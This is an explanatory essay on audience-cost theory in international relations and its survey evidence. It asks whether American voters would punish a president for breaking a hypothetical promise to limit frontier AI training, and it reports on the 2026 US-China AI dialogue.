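# Audience costs and promises of AI restraint: would voters punish a leader who broke one?

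## What is an audience cost, and what would a promise of AI restraint be?

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment, beyond any damage from the policy itself. The idea comes from the study of international crises. A president who threatens war over an invasion and then does nothing may lose support at home for breaking his word. A foreign government that expects this has a reason to take his threat seriously. Political scientists have argued over this claim for three decades. Some have tested it in surveys, and historians have looked for it in archives, but they disagree about how large the damage is and whether leaders consider it.

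The same reasoning might apply to a promise to limit AI development. American and Chinese laboratories are competing to build the most capable AI systems. A limit that both countries kept would slow that competition, but each government would need a reason to believe the other would keep it. If American voters would punish a president who broke such a promise, officials in Beijing would have one reason to believe him. They would need a different reason if voters were indifferent or approved.

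The political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance, in which the audience cost of backing down rises the longer the public confrontation lasts. He focused on leaders who threaten to act and then do not, which scholars call backing out. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he wrote more broadly of leaders who fail to follow through on a "threat or commitment", and a promise not to act is also a commitment. Most of the evidence concerns threats of force, so how well it applies to promises of restraint is an open question.

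An audience cost is the extra support a leader loses because he had promised not to do what he did. Suppose two presidents take the same action with the same results, but only one had promised not to take it. In an invented example, the approval of the president who made no promise falls from 50 to 46 percent because some voters dislike the action, while the approval of the one who promised falls from 50 to 39. The second president loses 11 points, 4 for the action and 7 for the broken promise, and only the 7 are an audience cost. Researchers can't observe both presidents in the same country at the same time, which is a large part of why they turned to survey experiments, where they can describe one leader to half of the respondents and the other leader to the rest.

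### What an audience cost is not

People often confuse voters' reaction to an unpopular policy with their reaction to a leader's inconsistency, and the two effects can even go in opposite directions. If voters had liked the action enough to add 10 points to a president's approval, a president who broke his promise by taking it would have lost 7 points for the inconsistency and still gained 3 overall. He would have incurred the full audience cost and had no reason to regret it.

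Loss of reputation abroad harms the country, because other governments trust its next promise less, whereas an audience cost falls on the leader at home. The two are connected because voters may punish a leader for harming the country's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post by scholars on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, summarises the usual argument that a leader who makes a threat "engages the national honor" and that the public thinks less of him once he has compromised it. The scholars doubt this. They contend that the loss of approval depends on whether voters judge the leader competent, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs. This matters for AI because a president whose broken promise put the United States far ahead of China could make a decent case that he had been competent, and voters who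 care mainly about competence might then punish him very little.

Legal penalties are the easiest to separate from audience costs. A statute could fine a laboratory for training certain models, and the laboratory would owe the fine whether or not voters noticed. A president's speech creates no such liability. A president might also lose support for going back on his word without breaking any law, for example by leaving a treaty through its exit clause.

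### Why a rival doubts a promise that will pay to break

Suppose a US president announces on television that no American laboratory will train a model above a stated limit as long as China observes the same limit. The limit might be an amount of training computation (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) or a score on a test of dangerous abilities. This is a restraint promise, a public commitment not to do something, and breaking it is called defection.

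A president could defect openly, by declaring that the promise no longer holds and letting a laboratory go ahead, or secretly, by letting the work proceed and telling nobody. Voters can only punish what they hear about, so he would face no punishment at home for a secret defection until someone exposed it. Two other features make this a harder case than a threat of war. First, the president does not train models himself, so his promise covers companies he does not run, and some voters may blame the company if it exceeds the limit. Second, the promise is conditional. If China exceeds the limit first, a president who follows has not defected, so the obvious excuse for a president who wants to defect is to claim that China did it first.

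Chinese officials may be sure that the president means what he says when he makes the promise. But they also have to consider what the president will want later, when an American laboratory may report that one large training run above the limit would put it well ahead, and when someone else may be president. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the standard source is again Fearon. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he asked why states fight wars that badly damage both sides when a bargain would let them avoid the damage. Part of his answer was that a bargain can be better for both sides and still fail, because one side can foresee that the other will have reason to break it.

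Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the outcome is worth 10 to the president if both countries keep the limit, and 14 if he breaks it while China keeps it. Chinese officials can also see that he would gain by breaking his promise. They expect him to do so and see little point in holding back their own laboratories, so the race continues even though both governments would have preferred the limit.

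The president could change this result by arranging a penalty for himself in advance. As Reiter (2025) recounts in the *Introduction* to a book on American security commitments, the economist Thomas Schelling worked out in the 1950s that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands. In the case of audience costs, that means creating a penalty for breaking the commitment later. If the president's public promise exposes him to a penalty worth 5, breaking the limit brings him 9 (14 minus 5) and keeping it brings him 10, so he keeps it. Chinese officials who understand American politics can work that out and rely on it.

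Fearon's 1997 article contrasted tying hands with sinking costs, where a leader spends money up front, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next. An AI counterpart might be a government that pays to dismantle a half-built data centre. A leader who ties his hands is penalised only if he breaks his word, so an honest leader loses little by doing it. But the method works only if the penalty would really follow a broken promise.

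A penalty is much less likely to deter a leader when the prize is a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI so large that rivals could no longer resist or catch up. If the 14 were 100, a penalty of 5 would make no difference to the decision. A decisive advantage would also weaken most of the penalties that normally support promises between states. China could not retaliate effectively against a country it could no longer resist, and its distrust would matter less to a government that no longer needed its cooperation. Punishment at home would be one of the few penalties left, which is the main reason to ask how large it is.

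Whether any lead in AI could be decisive in this sense is disputed, but a promise of restraint can fail merely because leaders believe that one could be. President Donald Trump has talked as though he believes this. At a press conference on November 20, 2026, he said of "super intelligence", or SI, his administration's preferred name for AI, that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a Chinese state-media report that cites CBS News. One line at a press conference is weak evidence of what a president thinks, but a Chinese official deciding whether to put 14 or 100 in the sum would still take note of it.

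### What the two governments have promised so far

As of late November 2026, neither Trump nor the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, has promised restraint on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), so the president in the example is still hypothetical. The two governments have agreed mostly to hold talks.

The United States and China took the main step in September, when Xi paid a state visit to Washington. The White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel through which each government can contact the other about AI incidents. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), and the next exchange is due by November. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"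 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in a post that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

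Trump's own remarks went further in that direction. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had already pointed out that he was rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them with their Chinese counterparts. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

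The next meeting was on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on China for the American government, had already set out the agenda for the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four items: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the direct channel. The list does not include a limit on training. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government's summary also mentioned greater cooperation on AI. The American government had not published its own when The Straits Times'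 *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared the next day.

The more concrete of the two new things to come out of Shenzhen was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said in a television interview on November 20 that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, where he wanted American labs to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

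This understanding has the form of a restraint promise, since it commits both countries not to do something, but it restricts how armed forces use AI and not what laboratories train. It would also be a poor basis for an audience cost, because voters who wanted to punish a violation would struggle to recognise one. The public learned of the understanding from a cabinet member, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found it in none of the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to settle which operations count as major.

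Back in Washington after meeting Xi, Trump told reporters that the two leaders were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a change of position, because he had insisted that regulating AI would help China. It adds that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If the guardrails never appear, Trump will have failed to deliver them, but he will not have broken a limit because he has not named one.

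His firmest public statements have opposed restraint. He has declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports, although he also said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". If voters do punish inconsistency, they could punish a president who had ruled out controls and then agreed to a training limit. The prospect of punishment, which might support a promise of restraint, would then discourage him from making one. Perhaps more likely, few voters would hold him to either remark, since both are vague enough for him to claim that he has kept to them.

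Chinese officials also have to judge how well this president could deliver on any promise. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to carry out his promises. He has about two years left in office, and the Constitution bars him from being elected president again. Voters could punish him for breaking a promise by lowering his approval rating and voting against his party, but they could not vote him out.

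## How is a public statement supposed to bind a leader?

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that negotiators can gain by giving up some of their options, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

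One of his examples is a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it, so she has no reason to believe him when he says he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer then makes a legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His statement is now true, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

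Schelling thought a loud public declaration could serve the same purpose as the bet, provided the buyer would lose an intolerable amount of prestige by going back on it and the seller understood this. He suspected that trade union officials did something similar when they stirred up their members before wage talks, until the officials could no longer accept a low offer and keep their positions. Governments, too, often seemed to make public statements before negotiations to turn opinion at home against any concession. Fearon's audience cost is a version of this last device.

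The method works only if people know both what the negotiator said and what he then did. The seller might also get the third person in the bet to release the buyer for a small fee, though this would be much harder if the buyer had made bets with many people. Voters are similarly hard to buy off, since no foreign government can pay millions of them. But a leader can try to talk them round, and Schelling expected a negotiator who gives way to look for an excuse, preferably by reinterpreting his commitment. An opponent who expects such an excuse will discount the commitment from the start. Both negotiators may also commit themselves to positions that no deal can satisfy, which would prevent a house sale and could lead to war in an international crisis.

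### Fearon's crisis, step by step

In Fearon's 1994 model, two governments dispute a prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate, which in the model means keeping the public confrontation going. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down suffers the audience cost that has built up so far. If either attacks, there is a war. Each leader knows how much a war would hurt his own side but can only estimate how much it would hurt his opponent.

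Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the game in a few symbols. A leader who goes to war loses *w*, after allowing for what he might win by fighting. His audience cost rises at a rate *c*, so he loses *c* × *t* if he backs down after a time *t*. At first this is less than *w*, and he would rather back down than fight. The two losses are equal when *t* = *w*/*c*, and from then on he has locked himself in, because he would rather fight than back down.

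In an invented example, the prize is worth 10 and the audience cost rises by 1 a week. Leader A expects to lose 6 by going to war, and leader B expects to lose only 2.

| Weeks of public confrontation | Cost of backing down | Leader A (war costs 6) | Leader B (war costs 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | would back down | would back down |
| 1 | 1 | would back down | would back down |
| 3 | 3 | would back down | would fight |
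| 7 | 7 | would fight | would fight |

A's threat is a bluff on the first day but a commitment by the seventh week, only because he would now suffer more at home for retreating. His army, his opponent and the territory are the same as before.

His opponent doesn't know at the start whether he faces a leader like A or one like B. By the third week, a leader like B can no longer retreat, and some leaders like A will already have backed down, because anyone who is going to back down would rather do it early, when voters would punish him less. So the longer a leader persists, the more likely it is that he would fight, and the more reason an opponent who wants to avoid war has to concede.

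Some bluffers hold out past the first day because the other side might concede first. Suppose A is deciding whether to quit now or wait one more week and then quit. If he quits on the first day, he loses nothing. If he waits, he either wins 10 or loses 1, so waiting is worthwhile if his opponent has a better than 1 in 11 chance of conceding that week. After five weeks, he loses 5 if he quits immediately and 6 if he quits a week later, so a chance just above 1 in 16 is enough. The longer a bluffer has held out, the smaller the chance of a concession he needs to continue, so both leaders can pass the point where they would retreat and end up in a war that neither wanted at the beginning.

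Unexpectedly, the model also implies that once a crisis has begun, visible military strength has no direct effect on who backs down. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016) explains that both governments knew about that strength in advance, and what matters from then on is the size of their audience costs. Suppose two leaders would each lose 6 in a war, but the audience cost of one rises by 2 a week and that of the other by 1. The first locks himself in after three weeks. If the second knows this, he concedes on the first day, when his audience cost is zero, rather than in the third week, when it is 3. Fearon thought this would favour democracies, though he offered the idea only as a "plausible working hypothesis".

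Even in theory, higher audience costs are not always an advantage. Özyurt changed one feature of the game by assuming that some leaders are stubborn and would never back down. Bluffers on the side with lower audience costs then give up at a faster rate, so a leader on that side who holds out gains a reputation for stubbornness sooner. This faster gain in reputation can outweigh the other side's advantage if the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or if stubborn leaders are common enough.

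### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997) distinguished between tying hands and sinking costs, and Leader A's case illustrates why the difference matters. Suppose A mobilises troops at a cost of 3 and makes no public threat. A war now leaves him 9 worse off and backing down leaves him 3 worse off. The difference is still 6, so he would still rather back down, and mobilising has not committed him to fight. It can only persuade his opponent indirectly, because a leader who expected to back down would be less likely to waste the money. An audience cost of 7 does commit him, because it makes backing down worse than fighting.

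In Fearon's separate models of the two signals, leaders never bluffed by creating a cost and then failing to respond when an opponent challenged them. For tying hands, Trager takes this to mean that a leader who is willing to fight loses nothing by making the most explicit threat he can. A vague threat should therefore look suspicious. Yet leaders often hedge, and Trager thinks it is still unclear how theories of crisis bargaining should account for that.

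Real measures do not always fit one type or the other. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation sinks a cost and also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. In his model, which includes both effects, leaders can bluff after all. Dismantling a data centre would likewise sink a cost and also make it slower and more expensive to exceed an AI limit later.

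### What the model takes for granted

Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, reduces the 1994 theory to five premises:

1. A leader who backs down suffers a cost on top of losing the prize.
2. That cost grows as the crisis escalates.
3. It can grow so large that the leader prefers war to backing down.
4. Leaders have no other means of putting pressure on each other.
5. Putting pressure on an opponent does not make it more costly for him to give way.

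If all five hold, escalating can commit a leader to fight, and the resulting risk of war discourages bluffing. Slantchev objects that the theory rests mainly on the first three, which Fearon assumed without modelling where they come from. Fearon did suggest that audience costs arise because domestic opponents would deplore the loss of credibility, face or honour. But this does not explain why voters would agree with them, or care more in the seventh week than in the first. Slantchev also doubts that the costs often grow large enough to make a leader prefer war. He has written that audience costs and reputation give leaders levers "that they barely have access to in practice".

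The last two premises are simplifications that later work has relaxed. Governments can move troops as well as make speeches. A public threat can also make it harder for the opponent to give way, because his own public is now watching. Fearon's evidence includes an example from 1755, when British troop movements made it harder for both the British and French governments to back down. Slantchev cites a model by Shuhei Kurizaki in which leaders can choose between public and private threats, and some choose private ones so that the opponent can back down more easily.

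Slantchev can think of only one mechanism that would make the cost grow during a crisis. A leader who wants support for a firm stand has to persuade the public that firmness is necessary. If he succeeds, the public becomes more belligerent, and retreating would then go against what voters want. They would punish him for the retreat itself and might not care that he had promised otherwise. This would bind a leader just as tightly in Fearon's game, but it is not strictly an audience cost, because voters are reacting to the policy, and the promise matters only because of the campaign that went with it.

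### Why would voters punish a broken word?

Fearon briefly defended audience costs by suggesting that if citizens could write a "wage contract" for their leader, they would want it to punish him for escalating a crisis and then backing down. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz replied that bluffing is sometimes the best strategy, as in poker, and asked why voters would punish a leader merely for getting caught. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) set out to settle this in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises* by working out what the ideal contract would be.

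In Ashworth and Ramsay's model, a leader can leave things as they are or demand more from a rival, which leads to either a settlement or a war. He knows more than the citizens do about his chances of winning a war, and he bears less of its cost. The citizens decide beforehand how likely they are to keep him in office after each of the three outcomes. Under the rule that serves them best, a leader who starts a crisis and settles is always less likely to stay in office than one who never started it. Whether he should also be less likely to stay than a leader who went to war depends on how well the country was doing before the crisis and how costly the war would be. Fearon's game needs citizens to punish settling more than war, so his intuition is right only under some conditions. The published version, *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*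 (Ashworth and Ramsay 2022), adds that citizens should base punishments on the outcomes they want, which need not mean punishing the actions they dislike.

However, voters would like to commit to this contract in advance, and citizens in the model apply it automatically. Real voters decide whether to punish the leader after he has backed down, when the country may be glad to have avoided a war and punishing him will not change what happened. They therefore have a commitment problem of their own, and an explanation of audience costs has to show why they would still punish him. Two explanations have been influential.

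Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, bases his account of audience costs on competence. Voters can't observe a leader's ability directly, but it affects how crises turn out, so they judge him by the results. A leader who is confident he can manage an intervention will carry out his threat, and one who doubts it may retreat. Voters who see a retreat can reasonably suspect that their leader is less able and prefer someone else. This requires only that they care who will handle the next crisis, even if the broken word doesn't anger them.

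The second explanation is that leaders keep their word to protect their credibility. Guisinger and Smith (2002) argue in *Honest Threats* that foreign governments believe only countries or leaders with an honest record, so leaders keep their word in order to be believed in later crises. Voters benefit too, because a country that others believe can get more of what it wants without fighting. But this gives voters a reason to remove a dishonest leader only if foreign governments hold the lie against him personally. If they hold it against the country, replacing him will not restore its credibility, and voters might as well keep him.

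Both explanations require voters to know a good deal, and much of what they know comes from people who want their votes. Slantchev modelled this problem in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (2006). His citizens want to punish policies they would have rejected if they had known what the leader knew. A leader who retreats will always say the retreat was wise. In a democracy the opposition can condemn it whether or not it was wise, so voters learn little from the criticism. In an autocracy the opposition may be too frightened to speak. Slantchev concluded that audience costs are hard to sustain when leaders, opponents and voters all pursue their own interests, and that free and unbiased media may matter more than the form of government. If so, voters would punish a president most for breaking his word when someone with no stake in the next election could show them that he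 had no good reason to break it.

### From threats to promises of restraint

A president who has promised to limit AI training is tempted to act, unlike the leader in Fearon's crisis, who is tempted to hold back. Schelling treated promises separately from threats, and thought an agreement needs promises whenever it leaves someone a reason to cheat. He compared the power to make promises to a corporation's "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be sued. Voters' ability to punish a president is similarly useful to him, since it lets him make agreements that he otherwise couldn't.

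Slantchev's first premise applies here only if voters learn of the defection, and a training run happens out of sight in a company's data centre. For cases like this, Schelling advised basing the bargain on something observable, even if it is not what the parties really care about. His example was a salesman who is paid commission on his sales because nobody can measure his effort. An AI agreement might similarly be based on chip counts or electricity use.

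The idea that audience costs grow over time is harder to apply to a promise of restraint. In a crisis, each new week of confrontation raises the penalty for backing down, while the expected harm from war stays the same. After a promise of restraint there may be no confrontation at all, and voters may gradually forget the speech. Meanwhile, the temptation to break the promise can grow as laboratories learn what a larger model could do. In the earlier example, the president kept his promise because breaking the limit would have gained him 4 but brought a penalty of 5. If the gain rises by 1 a year and the audience cost stays the same, he breaks the promise in the third year, when the gain is 6. The promise therefore becomes less believable over time, unlike a threat in Fearon's model. The president could counter this by continuing to argue in public that exceeding the limit is dangerous. Voters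 he persuaded would punish him for the policy as well as for the broken promise, so Slantchev's mechanism would work in favour of restraint.

In the threat model, the audience cost has to be worse for the leader than war, and for a promise of restraint it has to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise. Chinese officials would also learn less by waiting than an opponent does in a crisis. A leader who bluffs in a crisis risks a larger audience cost every week, so persisting is some evidence that he is serious. A president who intends to break the promise in two years loses nothing by observing the limit until then, and until a laboratory can exceed it, he will look exactly like a president who intends to keep it for good.

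The premise that leaders have no other means of pressure fits promises badly, because governments can support a promise in other ways. Schelling thought many agreements hold only because each side values the further agreements it would lose by cheating. He suggested dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side ever risks much and each can see whether the other keeps its word. He also noted that two countries that wanted to keep an island out of military use might have to make the island useless. If two governments used methods like these, an AI limit would not have to depend on audience costs alone.

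Binding both leaders is also less dangerous when they have committed to the same training limit than when they have committed to incompatible demands, which may lead to war. Leaders bound to the same limit would both keep it, so it would help if an American promise put pressure on Chinese leaders to make one too. But each promise would probably be conditional on the other, so voters would need some way to check a president's claim that China had cheated first.

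Even when a leader has clearly broken a promise, voters may like the result. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, criticises earlier models for assuming that citizens always punish a leader who breaks a commitment and never one who keeps it. In Park's model, citizens dislike inconsistency but also care about the outcome. They become more willing to support the leader's decision when the issue is complex or important to them, so commitments bind least in complicated, high-stakes negotiations, where other theorists expected them to bind most. Park's examples include a promise not to do something, which was Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras's commitment to accept no more austerity during the country's debt crisis. He broke it, and voters re-elected him in 2015.

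## Do voters punish leaders who make threats and back down?

Political scientists distrust using the later election results of leaders who threatened force and backed down to answer this question, because of a selection effect. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down take care to avoid having to do so, so most retreats on record come from leaders who expected little punishment.

Suppose 100 leaders are tempted to bluff. If they backed down, voters would take 20 points off the approval of 50 of them and 2 points off the approval of the other 50. If all 100 know this, the first 50 never bluff. A researcher who averages the losses of the leaders who did bluff will find an audience cost of 2 points, although the average across all 100 would have been 11. The larger penalties are missing from the record because they deterred leaders from bluffing. A history of AI limits would have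 the same gap, since a president who feared the voters would either keep to his limit or not announce one.

Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, tried to get round the problem statistically. They used a structural model, which assumes that leaders are playing a particular crisis game, to estimate the audience costs that would best explain leaders' choices, including costs the leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They conclude that these costs can be large enough to make war preferable to a concession, especially for leaders of highly democratic states. Slantchev doubted that audience costs could be that large. But Kurizaki and Whang's estimate depends on how well the assumed game describes real crises, so somebody who rejects the premises of crisis-bargaining theory has little reason to accept it.

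Most researchers have used survey experiments instead. They invent a crisis and randomly choose which respondents read that the president backed down, so a real leader's caution can't affect which cases the researchers observe.

### Tomz's invasion scenario

Many of these experiments are variations on one that Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, published in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He surveyed a random sample of 1,127 American adults over the internet in 2004. They read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the attacker's political system, motives and military strength, and whether the invasion would affect the safety and economy of the United States, so that the result wouldn't depend on the details of one crisis.

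Some respondents then read that the president stayed out. Others read that he threatened to use force but did not follow through. In both versions the attacker conquered its neighbour, so the outcome was the same whether or not the president had made a threat.

In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009), 49 percent of respondents who read about the empty threat disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33 percent of those who read that he stayed out. The audience cost is the difference, 16 percentage points, and Tomz estimates a 95 percent chance that the true figure lies between 10 and 22.

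The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, for instance by displaying military force or making limited use of it. That fits Fearon's assumption that audience costs grow as a crisis escalates, although Tomz varied what the president did, not how long the confrontation lasted. A promise of AI restraint has no obvious equivalent to these military steps. A president could make the promise more solemn by repeating it or signing something, but it would be a guess that this increases the penalty for breaking it, as military escalation did for threats.

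Tomz also looked at why people disapproved. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72 percent blamed the president's inconsistency in "saying one thing and doing another". The share falls to 61 percent when those who thought he had been incompetent to misread the situation are excluded. Most respondents were concerned about the country's international reputation for resolve, and a minority said that leaders ought to be honest. The minority's reason applies more easily to AI, because voters could call a president dishonest for breaking a training limit to get ahead of China but would not call him irresolute.

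The 16-point estimate of the audience cost may be somewhat too high. Levy and colleagues note that experiments of this kind generally treat "staying out" as a public statement that the country will stay out. A president who then stays out has kept his word. The experiments therefore compare a leader who broke his word with one who kept it, whereas an audience cost is defined by comparison with a leader who made no commitment at all. If voters give any credit for a kept promise, the 16 points include it.

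A penalty of 16 points also does not show that a threat is credible. In Fearon's model, a leader is locked in only when backing down would hurt him more than fighting, and Tomz did not measure how much fighting would hurt a leader politically. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made this criticism and ran two large survey experiments that measured the president's approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A survey about AI would similarly need to compare how voters rate a president who breaks a limit with how they rate one who keeps it while a rival pulls ahead.

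### What if the president has a good excuse?

The president in Tomz's story gives no reason for changing his mind, but a real president surely would. In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested a version in which the president says he changed course because of new information learned since the threat. Voters punished him less for backing down. Levy and colleagues repeated the test with 378 respondents, who read about a president who threatened force, backed down and cited new information. They rewarded him for changing course.

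Schelling had expected negotiators to look for such excuses, and the result suggests that a fairly easy excuse is enough. Voters also have some reason to accept one, because a leader who drops a threat after learning something may look more capable than one who carries it out regardless. Voters who care about who will handle the next crisis would want the more capable leader.

A president who breaks an AI limit will usually have new information, because laboratories keep finding out what larger models can do and intelligence agencies will keep reporting on what China is building.

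The excuse might be weaker in practice for two reasons. Survey respondents read the president's explanation without hearing an opposition politician call it a lie. Real opponents would have every reason to do so, although Slantchev argued that voters learn little from critics who would have attacked the decision anyway. Levy and colleagues also found that new information helped a president less when he had promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in, which is closer to what breaking a promise of AI restraint would look like.

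### Were voters punishing the retreat or the threat?

One of Tomz's two presidents threatened a foreign country with force and then broke his word, while the other did neither. Some people dislike such threats whatever happens afterwards. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this reaction a belligerence cost and distinguish it from the inconsistency cost that the theory is about. They argue that the standard experiment may overestimate how much the public cares about inconsistency, because it adds the two costs together.

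Adding a third president, who makes the same threat and carries it out, helps separate the penalty for belligerence from the penalty for inconsistency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of voters approve of the president who stays out, 54 percent approve of the one who threatens and fights, and 44 percent approve of the one who threatens and backs down. The standard experiment would find an audience cost of 16 points, the gap between the first president and the last. Six of those points appear to be a penalty for belligerence, because approval is that much lower for the president who made a threat and kept his word than for the one who stayed out. The other 10 appear to be a penalty for inconsistency, because they separate two presidents who made the same threat.

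Even this comparison doesn't fully separate the two costs, because the third president also sent troops into a war. His 54 percent depends on what people think of both the war and the threat. If voters like the war, his rating goes up, which makes the belligerence cost look smaller than it is and the inconsistency cost look larger. Policy preferences are hard to keep out of any of these comparisons.

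The two costs also come from different voters. Hawks, who are readier to use force, tend to worry that inconsistency will damage the country's reputation, while doves worry at least as much about the damage from belligerence. A dove who rates the president lower after an empty threat may object to the threat but welcome the retreat. Duck of Minerva's post cites Kertzer and Brutger for a similar political divide, in which liberals are less likely than conservatives to care about inconsistency.

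A promise not to train a model threatens nobody, so a guess at how voters would react to a broken AI limit should leave out whatever part of the 16 points is a belligerence cost and count only the inconsistency cost. If the results on hawks hold for AI, the voters who account for most of the inconsistency cost may well be the ones most pleased to see the United States overtake China.

### Or were they punishing incompetence?

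*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (Nomikos and Sambanis, 2019) reports the experiments behind the Duck of Minerva post's claim that voters care more about competence than reputation. Some American respondents read the usual story about a US president, and others read the same story about the leader of a named foreign country. An American who punishes empty threats to protect America's reputation has no reason to mind when a foreign leader makes one. Yet respondents disapproved of both US and foreign leaders who backed down. The audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out than of US presidents who did.

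Nomikos takes this as a sign that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, and that the survey prompts them to say so. The finding could be more encouraging for AI promises than he suggests. If people dislike inconsistency in general, they should also dislike a leader who breaks a promised limit on AI training, whereas a concern for military resolve would not extend to that case. His worry about prompting is harder to dismiss, because respondents read a few lines about a leader who most noticeably contradicted himself and then have to give an opinion of him.

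Their other experiment examined what respondents assume when a story leaves out details. Readers who learn that the president backed down may assume he discovered that the enemy was stronger than he had thought, or that he had misjudged the situation from the start. Readers of the other version may assume different reasons for his staying out. So the two groups differ in more than whether the president kept his word. Nomikos and Sambanis found that what they call incompetence costs accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

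In one survey experiment, researchers told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, respondents thought less of a president who stayed out, because he had passed up a good opportunity. That reduced the measured audience cost, which is the gap between their opinion of him and their opinion of a president who threatened to intervene and backed down. The measure therefore depended on whether respondents thought an intervention would succeed, even though neither president intervened.

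The finding does not refute every version of audience costs theory, since Alastair Smith's version was about competence. But voters who care about competence might excuse a president who broke an AI limit, and might also think less of one who kept it. If advisers had said that a larger model was likely to work safely and put the country ahead, a president who kept his promise might seem to have passed up a good opportunity.

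In a September 2019 post on Duck of Minerva, Nomikos applied the argument to Donald Trump's threats against Iran. He cited a poll in which only 12 percent of Americans supported a pre-emptive attack, and inferred that voters would not punish Trump if his threats came to nothing. He allowed one exception, since leaders can change how the public sees a conflict and create support for fighting. Nomikos also collected findings that women, liberals and Latino respondents care less about reputation or prefer more peaceful options, and concluded that the reputational mechanism probably doesn't apply to most individuals. That goes further than his evidence, because a group can care less than average about its country's reputation and still care enough to withdraw some support.

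### How much would any of this matter in an election?

Tomz asked whether people approved of how the president had handled one situation, but in an election voters choose between him, or his party, and someone else. Sarah Croco, Michael Hanmer and Jared McDonald, who re-examined audience costs in more realistic settings in 2021, distinguished approval of a leader's conduct in the crisis from approval of the leader in general. If voters judged a president on ten matters and gave each the same weight, a 16-point loss on one would lower his overall approval by less than 2 points. That might still decide a close election, but it's a small loss compared with something a president badly wants.

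The president in Tomz's story has no name or party, and party loyalty could reduce the audience cost further for a real one. Bonilla's *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability* reports two survey experiments on promises about immigration and human trafficking. People who shared the politician's party distinguished between kept and broken promises, while people from the other party did not. A president's opponents may have little approval left to withdraw. If foreign policy works the same way, most of any audience cost has to come from the president's own supporters.

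Bonilla also found that respondents took promise-keeping into account when asked about accountability, but not when asked about approval. Tomz, however, did find an effect on approval. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Bonilla studied domestic issues and promises that weren't threats of force. But promises of AI restraint aren't threats of force either, so it would be unwise to assume that Tomz's larger effect applies to them.

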